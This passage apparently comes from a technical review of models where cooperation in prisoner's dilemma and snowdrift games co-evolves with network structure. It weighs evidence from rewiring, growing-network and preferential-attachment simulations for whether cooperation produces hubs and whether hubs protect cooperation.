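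The model also supports the claim that cooperation makes degrees more unequal. The test proposed in the first section was to keep the linking rule and remove the cooperators, which the avalanches come close to doing. Eguíluz and colleagues found that the degree distribution had an exponential tail whenever cooperation peaked. When most players then switched to defection, the distribution quickly returned to that of a random network, although the linking rule had not changed.

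Evidence for the last step, that unequal degrees protect cooperation, is weaker. The ratio of the variance in degree to the mean is 1 in the random starting network, and it ends clearly higher only when p is large. Yet more than 90% of players cooperate even when p is small. On the fixed random network, where the variance is nearly the same as in the final networks at small p, only 58% cooperate at T = 1.35 and 38% at T = 1.55. Most of the increase in cooperation at these values of T must therefore come from rewiring itself and does not require large differences in degree. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, likewise reports that letting players rewire or choose partners often promotes cooperation where defection would otherwise win.

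The ordinary variation in the number of contacts in a random network is often enough to meet the conditions for a stationary state. At T = 1.35, a defector with five cooperating contacts earns 6.75, so to avoid copying it, each of those contacts needs a cooperating contact of its own who earns at least 7. About 70% of players in a random network with an average degree of 8 have seven or more contacts. Dissatisfied defectors keep rewiring until they either meet a cooperator who earns more and copy it, or find cooperators they can exploit without being copied.

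Compact clusters, which protect cooperators on a lattice, do not explain the result either. In the basic model, a player's contacts were at most 6% more likely to be linked to each other than in a random network. When players chose 1% of their new partners from their contacts' contacts, this clustering increased a hundredfold, but most of the other results hardly changed.

At high T the leaders have many more contacts, and they may be more important there. But forcing a leader to defect changes its strategy and not its number of contacts, so the result shows that the population depends on what leaders do, but not that it needs them to have many contacts. A more direct test would stop all rewiring in a final network, assign strategies at random, and compare the outcome with that on a random network with the same number of links. These simulations did not include this test.

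## How fast players rewire compared with how fast they copy

In the previous section's model, only defectors could leave a contact, and the speed of rewiring mostly determined how long the population took to settle. When cooperators can leave too, and players sometimes copy a contact who earned less, the speed of rewiring can determine whether cooperation survives. The best-known study of this is *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, who wanted to explain cooperation among people with many contacts. Film actors, for example, have about 30 co-actors on average, so under the weak-selection rule (b/c > k) the benefit of helping would have to be more than about 30 times its cost for cooperation to spread among them.

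### Competing over a link

The simulations start with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, who all have the same number of randomly chosen contacts. Most runs use an average degree of 30. The hardest game in the study has T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, which is the b/c game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Players add up their payoffs over all contacts.

Each step of the simulation is either a copying event, in which a random player compares itself with a random contact, or a rewiring event for one link. A player is satisfied with a link if the player at the other end cooperates. If the other player defects, the dissatisfied player wants to redirect the link to a random contact of that defector.

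| Players on the link | Who wants to leave | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Nobody | The link stays |
| Cooperator and defector | The cooperator | The cooperator moves the link with probability p, otherwise it stays |
| Two defectors | Both | One of them moves the link, and p decides which |

If A and B are the two players and E is a player's accumulated payoff, the probability that A gets its way is

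p = 1/[1 + e^(−0.005(E_A − E_B))]

The same formula gives the probability that B copies A in a copying event. The factor 0.005 is the selection strength. Suppose A is a cooperator, B is a defector, and half of each player's 30 contacts cooperate. A earns 15 − 15 = 0 and B earns 15 × 2 = 30. Earning less lowers A's chance of moving the link only slightly, to 46%.

A player can choose one of the defector's contacts without knowing anything about the wider population. The authors argue that people tend to meet friends of friends anyway, and that a defector's contacts are good candidates because the defector has also been looking for cooperators.

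This rule matters for the feedback loop because a player cannot lose contacts through rewiring while it cooperates, but it can gain them when other players redirect links to it. Two cooperators never break their link, and when a cooperator and a defector compete, the cooperator keeps its end of the link whatever the outcome. Defectors can both gain and lose contacts.

### The threshold

W is the time scale of copying divided by the time scale of rewiring, so when W is large, players change contacts often compared with how often they reconsider their strategy. Each step is a copying event with probability 1/(1 + W) and a rewiring event otherwise. At W = 4, four steps in five are rewiring events on average.

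With an average degree of 30 and b/c = 2, every run ended in defection when W was small, and cooperators took over completely once W exceeded about 4. At W = 0, the results were roughly those of a population where everyone meets everyone, so the network alone had almost no effect. In the table, a round is the time in which each player makes one copying decision, on average.

| W | Share of events that are rewiring | Times a given link comes up per round | Outcome |
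|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | Defectors take over, degrees stay equal |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.03 | Defectors take over, degrees become mildly unequal |
| About 4 | 80% | 0.27 | The threshold, where degrees are most unequal |
| Well above 4 | More than 80% | More than 0.27 | Cooperators take over, degrees are less unequal |

The cooperator in the example shows roughly why rewiring speed matters. In each round, it has a 50% chance of picking a defecting contact and a 54% chance of then copying that contact, so it has a 27% chance of switching to defection. At W = 4, it also replaces about 1.8 of its 15 defecting contacts per round, or nearly seven before it is likely to switch. At W = 0.5, it would replace fewer than one in that time.

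The threshold rose steadily as the average degree went from 10 to 40. A given link comes up 2W/k times per round, where k is the average degree, so a player with more contacts needs a larger W to escape from the same share of its defectors. The same relation appears in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross, 2009), where copying a strategy changes the character of all a player's links at once, whereas rewiring changes one link. With an average degree of 20, and if players with the more successful strategy nearly always win the competition for links, the threshold for almost complete cooperation is 20 rewiring events in every 21 events. At that point copying and rewiring alter links equally fast. This corresponds to W = 20 rather than 4 because the game and the rewiring rule differ, so values of W from different models cannot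 be compared directly.

### Why hubs are largest at the threshold

As W increased, the best-connected player's number of contacts rose, peaked almost exactly where cooperation began to win, and then fell. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts attribute this to the number of cooperators who survive the early rounds.

When W is well below the threshold, cooperators react too slowly and disappear before they can collect many links. Near the threshold, a few cooperators survive for a long time and become hubs, because everybody else keeps searching for cooperators. When W is well above the threshold, many cooperators survive and share the redirected links. For example, if rewiring moves 3,000 links to cooperators, each gains 300 contacts on average when ten cooperators remain, but only six when 500 remain. Rewiring also stops once everybody cooperates, because nobody is dissatisfied any more, and this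 happens sooner when W is large.

Two results also fit this explanation. With W fixed at 2, the largest hubs appeared at the temptation T where the population changed from full cooperation to full defection. When W was small, degrees were most unequal in the snowdrift game with a high T. Under those conditions, a minority of cooperators cannot eliminate the defectors but is hard for them to eliminate, so it can survive for a long time.

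The peak is good evidence that cooperators make degrees more unequal, which is the second step of the loop. When defectors take over, the linking rule stays the same. Every link then joins two defectors, so rewiring never stops, but inequality in degree settles at a low residual level. The difference between that level and the peak must come from cooperators.

It is harder to establish whether the hubs then rescue cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts conclude that they do, and that the feedback between strategies and contacts is strongest at the threshold. If so, the feedback matters most where cooperation is in danger. But large hubs would also appear at the threshold if they were only a by-product of a few cooperators surviving for a long time. The simulations never keep players' numbers of contacts equal while letting them rewire, so they cannot separate the two possibilities.

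### What a hub contributes when cooperation is costly

In the fixed networks of Santos and Pacheco, cooperating hubs won because they earned more than their contacts. Hubs are very unlikely to help in this way near this threshold, where cooperators are rare, because a cooperator loses 1 on every defecting contact. For example, a cooperating hub with 100 contacts, ten of whom cooperate, earns 10 − 90 = −80.

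This hub can still spread cooperation because many players can copy it. The table compares it with an ordinary cooperator who has the same share of cooperating contacts. We assume that each defector connected to either player has 30 contacts and no other cooperator to exploit, and so earns 2.

| | Ordinary cooperator | Cooperating hub |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 30 | 100 |
| Cooperating contacts | 3 | 10 |
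| Accumulated payoff | −24 | −80 |
| Defectors who copy it per round | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| Its chance of switching to defection per round | 0.48 | 0.54 |

An ordinary cooperator is more likely to become a defector than to convert one. The cooperating hub has 90 defecting contacts, and each compares itself with the hub once in 30 rounds on average. They copy the hub in 40% of these comparisons, so it converts more than one defector per round.

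On a fixed network under weak selection, a defecting hub would have the same advantage as a cooperating hub. Here, the rewiring rule protects only cooperators from losing contacts, so they are more likely to become hubs.

The advantage disappears if payoffs matter more. With a selection strength of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the hub in the table would win over only 0.05 defectors per round and would itself switch with probability 0.89, making it worse off than the ordinary cooperator. This agrees with the simulations, where stronger selection raised the threshold. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts explain that weaker selection lets cooperators survive longer, giving rewiring more time to bring them together.

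### Who has to do the rewiring

In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) used the same model but let cooperators and defectors differ in how eagerly they compete for a link. They set W to 2.5 and the average degree to 30. Cooperation did best when only cooperators were eager and worse when only defectors were, as expected, since eager cooperators escape defectors sooner.

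More surprisingly, cooperation did better than on a fixed network even when cooperators never rewired. A link between a cooperator and a defector then always stays, because the defector is satisfied and the cooperator does not rewire. Only links between two defectors move, and some of them end up attached to cooperators, so every new contact a cooperator gains is a defector who exploits it.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues conclude that defectors make degrees unequal by searching for victims, and that this inequality helps cooperators. This is some of the better evidence for the third step of the loop, because cooperators here cannot avoid defectors by choosing partners. But the rewiring also gives cooperators more contacts than defectors on average. The example of the hub suggests that this alone could help cooperators, since more players would then copy them, so inequality across the network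 as a whole might add little.

In a second set of simulations, players copied a contact's eagerness to rewire together with its strategy, starting from a random mixture and with W capped at 5. Each game had a benefit b of T and a cost c of T − 1. Cooperators evolved to rewire quickly only when T was between about 1.8 and 2.1 (b/c between about 2.3 and 1.9), where the two strategies were closely matched. At lower T, cooperators won so easily that their eagerness hardly changed. At higher T, defectors soon dominated, and although they also evolved to rewire faster, the pressure to do so weakened.

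W, the speed of rewiring relative to copying, need not be a fixed feature of a population. Where cooperation is contested, selection favours the fast rewiring that cooperation needs, but it does so in defectors as well as cooperators, and defectors that rewire faster make it harder for cooperators to win.

### Far above the threshold

If rewiring is much faster than copying, the network reaches a steady state before anyone changes strategy, which simplifies the mathematics. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, assume that links form and break at rates that depend on the strategies of the two players. In the steady state, the fraction of possible links that are active is different for two cooperators than for a cooperator and a defector. Multiplying each payoff by the corresponding fraction gives a new game, and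 strategies spread as if everyone played that game with everyone else.

In their main example, cooperation has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. There, 62% of the possible links between cooperators are active, compared with only 17% of those between cooperators and defectors.

| | Original payoff | Share of links active | Effective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperate) | 0.5 | 62% | 0.31 |
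| S (cooperating with a defector) | −0.5 | 17% | −0.08 |
| T (defecting on a cooperator) | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 33% | 0 |

R is now larger than T, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which either strategy wins if it is common enough. This happens when (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC is greater than c/b, where φ is the share of each type of link that is active. In the example, the left side is 0.73 and c/b is 0.5. Cooperators win if they start above about 37% of the population, so a lone cooperator would probably fail.

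Cooperators gain contacts in this model. If 50 of 100 players cooperate, a cooperator has about 38 contacts on average and a defector about 25. But the result depends only on these averages, so cooperation here doesn't need hubs.

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, take the same limit for players who can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The strength of the tie between two players is always the average of their two levels, so a more cooperative player has stronger ties with everyone. If m is the average level in the population, a player at level y earns more than one at a lower level x when

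(b − c)m > c(x + y)

When all cooperation levels are close to m, x + y is about 2m and the condition becomes b/c > 3. In the simulations, the changing network likewise did no better than a fixed one until b was about three times c, and did much better above that. On the fixed network, where everyone has equal ties with everyone, the size of b made no difference, because all players receive the same amount of help and their payoffs differ only by cost. Without noise, all players end at the same level of cooperation, so their ties become equally strong.

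Fast rewiring can make cooperation unstable. Zschaler and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game with 100,000 players. They had players compare the average earnings of all cooperators and all defectors instead of individual payoffs, partly to prevent a few rich players from collecting unrealistic numbers of links. As rewiring became faster, cooperation began to swing up and down, and the swings grew until almost everyone cooperated for long periods between sudden collapses into defection.

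The collapses start when nearly all links join two cooperators. In the model, two cooperators earn 0.6 each, and a defector earns 1 from a cooperator. A player with 20 cooperating contacts raises its payoff from 12 to 20 by defecting. It gains on all 20 links at once, while rewiring can remove them only one at a time. Defection then spreads until cooperators and defectors are mixed again and rewiring can start to separate them. The quiet periods lasted longer in larger populations. Very small populations could reach full cooperation and stay there, since no player had a defector left to copy.

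Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts would not have seen such collapses after a takeover, because a run is over once everyone cooperates. Neither model includes players who occasionally defect at random. Such defections could also let defectors invade a population that looked safe.

### Following the variance and the hubs

The simulations by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts record how unequal degrees are at the end of a run. *Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics* instead follows one population through time. Its 10,000 players start with eight contacts each and play the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2. After every six rounds of play and copying, 100 randomly chosen players each drop the contact who defected most often and link to one of that contact's other contacts. Players don't compete over whether a link changes, so even a cooperator with a low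 payoff can always make the switch.

Cooperation first fell as defectors exploited the cooperators around them, then rose until everybody cooperated. As the variance in degree rose, the degree distribution developed a power-law tail. In runs with 1,000 players, the number of players who had to rewire for cooperators to win rose with T and with the average degree. If players copied for too many rounds between rewiring events, cooperators disappeared. These results are consistent with a threshold in W.

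Yet rewiring was very slow, with 100 rewiring events for every 60,000 copying decisions, or a W of about 0.002. The average degree and the temptation were much lower than in the hardest case above, and a cooperator in the weak game loses nothing on a defecting contact, which may be why so little rewiring was enough.

The rising variance is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because choosing new partners from a dropped player's contacts favours hubs automatically, much as preferential attachment does. A player with 40 contacts appears in 40 lists and a player with four in four, so a randomly chosen contact of a randomly chosen player is likely to have many contacts. Cooperators have an extra advantage because players drop only defectors, but the study does not measure how much of the variance comes from each cause.

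Links between hubs help cooperators on fixed scale-free networks, but the hubs in the final network were mostly linked to players with few contacts. Cooperation won anyway, which suggests that rewiring can make up for this, at least when T is low.

By limiting how large hubs could become, Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016), in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, came closer to testing whether hubs are needed. Players sit on a square lattice and start with 12 contacts. The four nearest are permanent and the other eight can be replaced. A player who rewires drops the replaceable contact with the lowest reputation, meaning the one who has cooperated least often. The player then links to the most reputable available player with probability 0.1, and otherwise to somebody at random.

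With global rewiring, players could choose new partners anywhere but paid a one-off cost of 0.2. With local rewiring, they could choose only players within three steps on the lattice, so nobody could have more than 24 contacts, twice the average. In runs with 400 players, cooperators took over under global rewiring and became hubs, and the variance in degree kept rising. Under local rewiring, cooperation did well for a while and then failed, and the variance stayed lower.

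Khoo and colleagues attribute the failure to the cap on hub size. This is plausible, but local rewiring also gives a cooperator far fewer places to escape to and keeps defectors within reach of the players they exploited before. A cleaner test would let players link anywhere but limit them to 24 contacts. The comparison also comes from single runs.

They also looked at the hubs in a larger population of 3,600 players, where the best-connected tenth all cooperated from early in the run. Links among these players were about 12 times as dense as in the network as a whole, but players with 3.5 times the average number of contacts would be linked to each other about that densely even if partners were chosen at random.

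The payoffs in this model also favour hubs. Two defectors each earn a small amount u, the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, and a cooperator earns nothing from a defector. These are the payoffs of the b/c game with c added to each and the result divided by b. Luthi and colleagues showed that adding a constant leaves the outcome unchanged only if everyone has the same number of contacts. Here the constant adds u per contact, so with u = 0.1 a hub with 50 contacts gains 3.8 more from it than a player with 12. If the two would otherwise have earned the same, the player with 12 now copies the hub 59% of the time instead of 50%, whatever the hub's strategy.

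When players could also copy how far others rewired, the value of reaching distant partners depended on how threatened cooperation was. In one set of runs, cooperators who rewired globally spread first and drove out the defectors. Cooperators who rewired locally then replaced them, because players no longer needed distant partners and finding them still reduced payoffs. This resembles the peak at the threshold, except that global rewiring fades here rather than inequality in the number of contacts.

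### Players who learn instead of copying

In all the models so far, slower rewiring is worse for cooperators. Weng and Lee (2025) report an exception in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*. Their players are artificial agents that use Q-learning. Each agent estimates the long-run value of each choice, updates its estimates after every round and usually picks the choice with the higher estimate. It keeps separate estimates for each contact, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another.

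In Weng and Lee's model, an agent who cooperated while a contact defected may drop that contact, and learns when doing so is beneficial. They varied how many rounds had to pass between opportunities to drop a contact. The networks had up to 100,000 agents with an average degree of 4, and their degree distribution followed a power law from the start. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, with D between 0 and 0.3.

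| Rounds between chances to rewire | Cooperation after a long run | Behaviour of hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 90% for most values of D up to about 0.18 | Hubs move strongly towards cooperation and stay there |
| 100 | Falls sharply, especially when D is above 0.15 | No tendency towards either choice at any degree |
| 10,000 | Recovers partly, but only when D is low | Hubs move towards cooperation, but more weakly |

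Cooperation was most fragile at the intermediate rewiring rate. Weng and Lee argue that frequent rewiring lets agents escape exploitation and very rare rewiring lets hubs slowly build up good relationships, but intermediate rewiring does neither.

The learning rule suggests why waiting 100 rounds is harmful. Agents' estimates move about 65% of the way towards a new value within ten rounds of the same choice and outcome. An agent who can leave an exploitative contact immediately may do so while still cooperating. After 100 rounds, it has probably learned to defect against that contact, and agents who defect are not allowed to leave. This does not explain the recovery at 10,000 rounds. Agents judge a contact by their total earnings since the last opportunity to rewire, so cooperation may recover because a longer wait gives them better information. The experiment changes the frequency of rewiring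 and the amount of information together, so it does not show which one matters.

The result does not contradict the threshold in W, because the models differ in several ways. The agents never copy each other, so defection cannot spread along links as it does in the other models, and a hub's earnings do not influence anyone else's strategy. An agent can also punish one defector without harming its cooperating contacts. The game is milder, with b/c about 6.6 at D = 0.18, compared with 2 in the hardest game of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, and agents have four contacts on average instead of 30. Because the hubs exist from the beginning, the model can show whether they stabilise cooperation, but not whether cooperators become hubs.

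The dip at 100 rounds also depends on how agents choose replacements. At D = 0.18, the dip appeared when agents who dropped a contact linked to someone at random. When they instead looked for a cooperator, or for an agent who behaved as they did, more than 80% of choices were cooperative at every waiting time. Agents using a simpler learning rule, which reacts only to whether recent earnings were satisfactory, did worst at a waiting time of around 1,000 rounds, even when they searched in this way.

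There are two reasons to be cautious about the recovery. First, it was only partial and appeared in runs of 10 million rounds. In runs of 100,000 rounds, agents who waited 10,000 rounds between chances to rewire had only about ten such chances, and cooperation stayed low for most values of D. Second, in the paper's sample of learned values from a cooperative population, defecting has the higher value whatever happened in the previous round. Agents who followed those values would cooperate only by accident, so the sample does not explain where the cooperation comes from.

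## Networks that grow by attaching newcomers to high earners

The models in the last two sections start with a full population and rearrange its links. Real groups often start small, and each newcomer has to choose whom to join. Poncela and colleagues described the feedback loop for their 2008 model of a growing network. In that model, newcomers tend to join high earners, so the game shapes the network from the beginning.

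### How newcomers choose

The network starts with three cooperators, all linked to each other. Players then join one at a time, and each makes two links to existing players. A newcomer is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. After every ten arrivals, everybody plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all their contacts. Each player then compares its earnings with those of a random contact. If the contact earned more, the player copies its strategy with the probability given by Santos and Pacheco's formula. Growth stops at 1,000 players, who have about four contacts on average.

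A newcomer links to player i with probability

(1 − ε + εE_i) / Σ_j (1 − ε + εE_j)

E_i is player i's total payoff from the last round only, and the sum covers everyone in the network. The parameter ε runs from 0 to just below 1 and sets how strongly payoffs affect who receives new links. The table shows how likely three players are to receive a link, compared with a player who earned nothing.

| Payoff in the last round | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.99 |
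|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 298 |
| 30 | 1 | 31 | 2,971 |

At T = 1.5, networks grown with ε near 0, where payoffs had little influence on attachment, had few players with many contacts, and their degree distribution had an exponential tail. With ε near 1, where payoffs mattered most, the distribution followed a power law. Cooperation also rose with ε. Poncela and colleagues call this increase somewhat counterintuitive, because a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same contacts, so a preference for high earners should help defectors.

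The results changed little as the number of newcomers per round varied from one to twenty. When players copied more often than newcomers arrived, the whole population ended up with one strategy instead of a mix of cooperators and defectors.

### Two newcomers

Suppose T = 1.5 and a newcomer links to two of the three founders, who still earn 2 each. If the newcomer cooperates, it also earns 2, and the two founders it joined now earn 3. The newcomer and these two founders become more attractive to the next newcomers. The newcomer also forms a triangle with its two contacts, which are already linked to each other. Poncela and colleagues argue that clusters of cooperators grow by adding such triangles. A player who gained all k of its contacts this way belongs to k − 1 triangles out of a possible k(k − 1)/2, a share of 2/k. The simulated networks show roughly this pattern, as do many real ones.

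If the newcomer defects, it earns 3 from the two founders it joins, who still earn 2 each. Each of these founders picks the newcomer for comparison one time in three and then copies it with probability 1/4.5, so it has a 7% chance of switching to defection in that round. This danger passes as the cluster grows, because a defecting newcomer can earn at most 2T, or 3 here, and a cooperator with more than three cooperating contacts earns more than that. The newcomer may then copy the cooperator.

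Now suppose the newcomer cooperates but joins a defecting hub. Counting the newcomer, the hub has 41 contacts, 21 of them cooperators, and earns 31.5. The newcomer's other contact also defects, so the newcomer earns nothing. It compares itself with the hub half the time and then copies it with probability 31.5/61.5, or 51%, so it has a 26% chance of switching to defection in the first round. After switching, it still earns nothing because all its contacts defect. With ε at 0.99, hardly any later newcomers will link to it.

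As on a fixed network, a defecting hub loses 1.5 for each contact that switches to defection. But while the network grows, new cooperators keep arriving to replace those the hub has converted.

### Why the hubs defect while the network grows

Cooperators tend to hold the hubs of fixed scale-free networks. While a network is growing by attaching newcomers to high earners, cooperators become less likely to hold its hubs as T rises, and at high T the largest hubs are mostly defectors.

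Poncela and colleagues explain this with a calculation. A cooperating hub with n cooperating contacts earns n, and a defecting hub with the same contacts earns Tn. When ε is close to 1, a hub's share of new links is roughly its share of all the payoffs in the network, so the defecting hub gains links T times as fast. Suppose all payoffs add up to 300 and each hub has 20 cooperating contacts. At T = 1.5, the ten newcomers who arrive before the next round give the defecting hub about 2 of their 20 links and the cooperating hub about 1.3. Half of these new contacts cooperate at first, which raises the hub's payoff and attracts more links.

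The factor T applies only if the two hubs have equally many cooperating contacts, and copying makes that less likely. A cooperating hub with 100 contacts may have converted 90 of them to cooperation. A defecting hub needs 60 cooperating contacts to earn as much at T = 1.5, but only 36 at T = 2.5. This would explain why defectors take over the hubs only as T rises.

Cooperation is most common among players with a moderate number of contacts, because they rarely receive new links. This gives them and their contacts time to copy each other as they would on a fixed network, where well-connected players usually become cooperators.

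The first step of the feedback loop therefore holds only in part. Higher payoffs do attract contacts, and members of cooperating clusters gain both. But when T is high, the players who gain the most contacts are defectors, who succeed by exploiting cooperators.

### How much cooperation inequality needs

Hubs cannot form in this model if everybody defects, because nobody earns anything that could attract newcomers. But they can form without many cooperators, and the most unequal networks, which appeared at the highest T, were not the most cooperative.

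A likely reason is that fewer players have most of the earnings when cooperators are scarce. For example, if T = 2.5, a defecting hub with five cooperating contacts earns 12.5. If ε = 0.99 and the other 500 players earn nothing, the hub's weight in the attachment formula is 12.4 and the others' combined weight is 5, so the hub receives about 71% of new links. If many clusters of cooperators also had earnings, they would attract some of these links.

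An earlier model gives a formula for the effect of cooperation on inequality. Ren, Wu and colleagues, in *Interplay between evolutionary game and network structure*, used the snowdrift game and let each newcomer make three links. The chance of receiving one was proportional to a player's payoff plus a constant W. In their approximate calculation, the share of players with k contacts falls as k to the power −γ, where

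γ = 3 + W/[3ρ(2 − ρ)]

and ρ is the share of players who cooperate. A smaller γ means larger hubs. More cooperation lowers γ, as the second step of the loop requires, but only if W is above 0. With W = 0, γ is 3 at any level of cooperation above zero. In the simulations, the degree distribution hardly depended on how harsh the game was.

Payoffs in that model are almost proportional to the number of contacts, so linking to high earners is nearly the same as linking to well-connected players. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) showed this more directly in *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*. They first grew networks in which every game paid both players 1, whatever their strategies, and hubs still formed. Switching to a prisoner's dilemma only weakly affected the degree distribution.

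These results weaken the second step considerably, because the linking rule needs cooperators to produce hubs only when mutual defection pays nothing.

### What happens when growth stops

In the 2008 simulations, players kept copying each other after the network had reached 1,000 players. Cooperation then rose, often by a lot, for T up to about 2.5, and died out at higher T. It rose because cooperators took over the hubs. Once the network stops growing, a defecting hub gets no new cooperators to exploit, so its payoff falls as its contacts copy it, until it copies a cooperator with a higher payoff. When T is above about 2.5, too few cooperators are left at the end of growth to take over the hubs.

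Cooperation thus survived even in part of the range above T = 2, where two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn more than two who always cooperated. This supports the third step of the loop, because hubs that formed during growth later helped cooperators.

The 2009 model by largely the same team gave the opposite result. It differs from the first model in three ways.

| | 2008 model | 2009 model |
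|---|---|---|
| Game | Weak prisoner's dilemma | b/c game |
| Whom players copy | Only contacts who earned more | Sometimes also contacts who earned less |
| Effect of payoff on the chance of a new link | Linear | Exponential |
| Cooperation after growth stops | Rises for T up to about 2.5 | Falls |

While the 2009 network was growing, cooperation was high if payoffs affected new links and hardly appeared if linking was random. After growth stopped, cooperation dropped, and it stayed above 50% only if b/c was very high. Poncela and colleagues then took the finished networks, made a random half of the players cooperators and let the players copy each other for 10,000 steps, which produced no significant cooperation.

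This restart is close to the test that was missing for the rewiring model with cooperating leaders. It separates the finished network from the process that produced it, and here the process, not the finished network, helped cooperators. The result is strong evidence against the third step in this model, but it may not carry over to less extreme networks. The chance of receiving a link rises exponentially with payoff, so very large hubs appeared even when the effect of payoffs was moderate. In the version where every game gave a payoff of 1, a strong effect of payoffs left more than 99.9% of players with only two links, while two of the three founders were linked to almost everybody.

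On such networks, the number of cooperators who happen to start near the largest hubs decides the outcome. Pinheiro and Hartmann found much the same on fixed networks whose inequality exceeded the level best for cooperation. Perc and Szolnoki also warn that cooperation may be less robust on these star-like networks than on ordinary scale-free ones.

The 2009 paper attributes the drop in cooperation after growth to the copying rule, since players who sometimes copy a lower-earning contact are known to cooperate less. The change of game probably contributed too, since Ichinose and Sayama found that hubs help cooperators much less in the b/c game.

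### The three founders

Poncela and colleagues mention only in a note that the founders of the 2008 model are cooperators, but this matters a great deal. The 2009 paper calculates how cooperating founders protect cooperation in the first round. Ten newcomers make 20 links to three founders, so each founder gains 6.67 contacts on average, half of them cooperators. Including the two other founders, each founder has 5.33 cooperating contacts out of 8.67 and earns 5.33b − 8.67c. A defecting newcomer exploits two founders and earns 2b, which is less than a founder earns if b/c is above 2.6. If the founders were defectors, a cooperating newcomer linked to two of them would earn −2c, whatever the benefit.

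Miller and Knowles (2015), in *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, reran the 2008 model with either cooperators or defectors as founders. At T = 2.2, defectors took over in all ten runs that started with three defectors, while the ten runs that started with three cooperators ranged from high cooperation to none. Across all values of T, they compared pairs of runs that differed only in their founders. The final level of cooperation differed in 178 pairs, and in 151 of these it was higher in the run with cooperating founders.

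Miller and Knowles suggest that chance events in the first rounds have lasting effects because the links never change after the network is complete. They therefore removed the lowest earners, usually 2.5% of players, whenever the population reached 1,000, and let it grow back. All ten runs with defecting founders at T = 2.2 then reached high cooperation. Runs with defecting founders took longer than those with cooperating founders, and it took up to 20,000 rounds for more than 95% of them to make the transition. In several thousand simulations, cooperation never collapsed once it was established.

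The players removed were probably mostly defectors surrounded by defectors, who earn nothing. Their replacements can join a cooperating cluster. Removing players at random produced less cooperation, but the founders' strategy still made no difference. Continued growth is therefore enough for cooperation to recover when the founders defect, and removing the poorest players increases cooperation further.

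Of ten runs with cooperating founders at T = 2.2, one never reached high cooperation, and its degree distribution fell off more steeply than in the other nine. All ten used the same linking rule and temptation, so the shortage of cooperators probably caused the steeper drop. A single run is weak evidence for the second step of the loop, but it fits the argument that hubs shrink when cooperators disappear.

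### Growing without a preference for high earners

In the 2015 model, newcomers were still more likely to link to high earners. *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks* (Miller and Knowles, 2016) removed this preference by letting newcomers link to existing players at random. Older players still had more contacts, but the degree distribution was exponential and there were no very large hubs. The table compares results averaged over ten runs for each setting.

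| Founders | Are the lowest earners removed? | Linking that produced more cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | No | To high earners |
| Defectors | No | At random, when T is below 1.3 |
| Either | Yes | To high earners |

The second row shows that linking to high earners can work against cooperation. Three defecting founders earn nothing from each other, but each earns T from every cooperating newcomer who links to it. At T = 1.2, a founder with three cooperating neighbors earns 3.6, and with ε at 0.99 it is about 357 times as likely to receive the next link as a player who earns nothing. The newcomers all link to the same few defectors, so they have little chance to link to each other and form a cluster, whereas random linking gives them that chance.

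When players who earned too little were removed, random linking supported at least as much cooperation as the original model of Poncela and colleagues. Cooperation therefore does not need very large hubs, although the oldest players' extra contacts may still help cooperators. Miller and Knowles describe their model as having no feedback from behaviour to network structure. That is true of how newcomers choose their contacts, but payoffs still influence who has contacts, because removed players lose all their links. *The Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Games on Randomly Growing Dynamic Networks* (Miller and Knowles, 2016) also reports that cooperation emerged whatever the founders did when players contributed to shared pools.

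Gomez Portillo (2012), in *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, simulated networks whose growth did not depend on payoffs. The simulations used the b/c game and started with 5,000 cooperators, and every newcomer was a defector. Newcomers linked either at random or preferentially to players with many contacts. Above a threshold in b/c, cooperation remained high and defectors were confined to poorly connected positions. The threshold was lower when newcomers preferred well-connected players, and it hardly changed with the average number of contacts, unlike the threshold on fixed networks.

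The reason is similar to the one given above for the cooperating cluster. If b/c is 3 and newcomers make two links, a defecting newcomer that links to two cooperators earns 6c. A cooperator whose contacts all cooperate earns 2c from each, so it earns more than the newcomer if it has more than three contacts. Defection may spread among players with few contacts, but it stops when it reaches better-connected players. A defector who does well gains no extra links, which probably helps explain why the hubs stay cooperative here but not in the 2008 model.

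Gomez Portillo concludes that if a network grows, explaining how cooperation starts only requires explaining a small "cooperative seed". The seed has to be larger when payoffs have less influence on copying. The three founders in the 2008 model are such a seed, and neither model explains where the seed comes from.

*Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (Sheng, Li and Wang, 2023) shows mathematically that growth can also help a lone cooperator. Its model starts with one cooperator in a small population of defectors, and one strategy takes over before more defectors arrive. In one example the population grows from two players to five and then to eleven. If payoffs do not affect how strategies spread, the cooperator's strategy has a 19.1% chance of taking over the final population, compared with 9.1% if all eleven players are there from the start. The advantage comes from spreading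 through a small group first, and a lone defector among cooperators would have the same advantage if all the newcomers cooperated. This part of the result therefore has little to do with cooperation.

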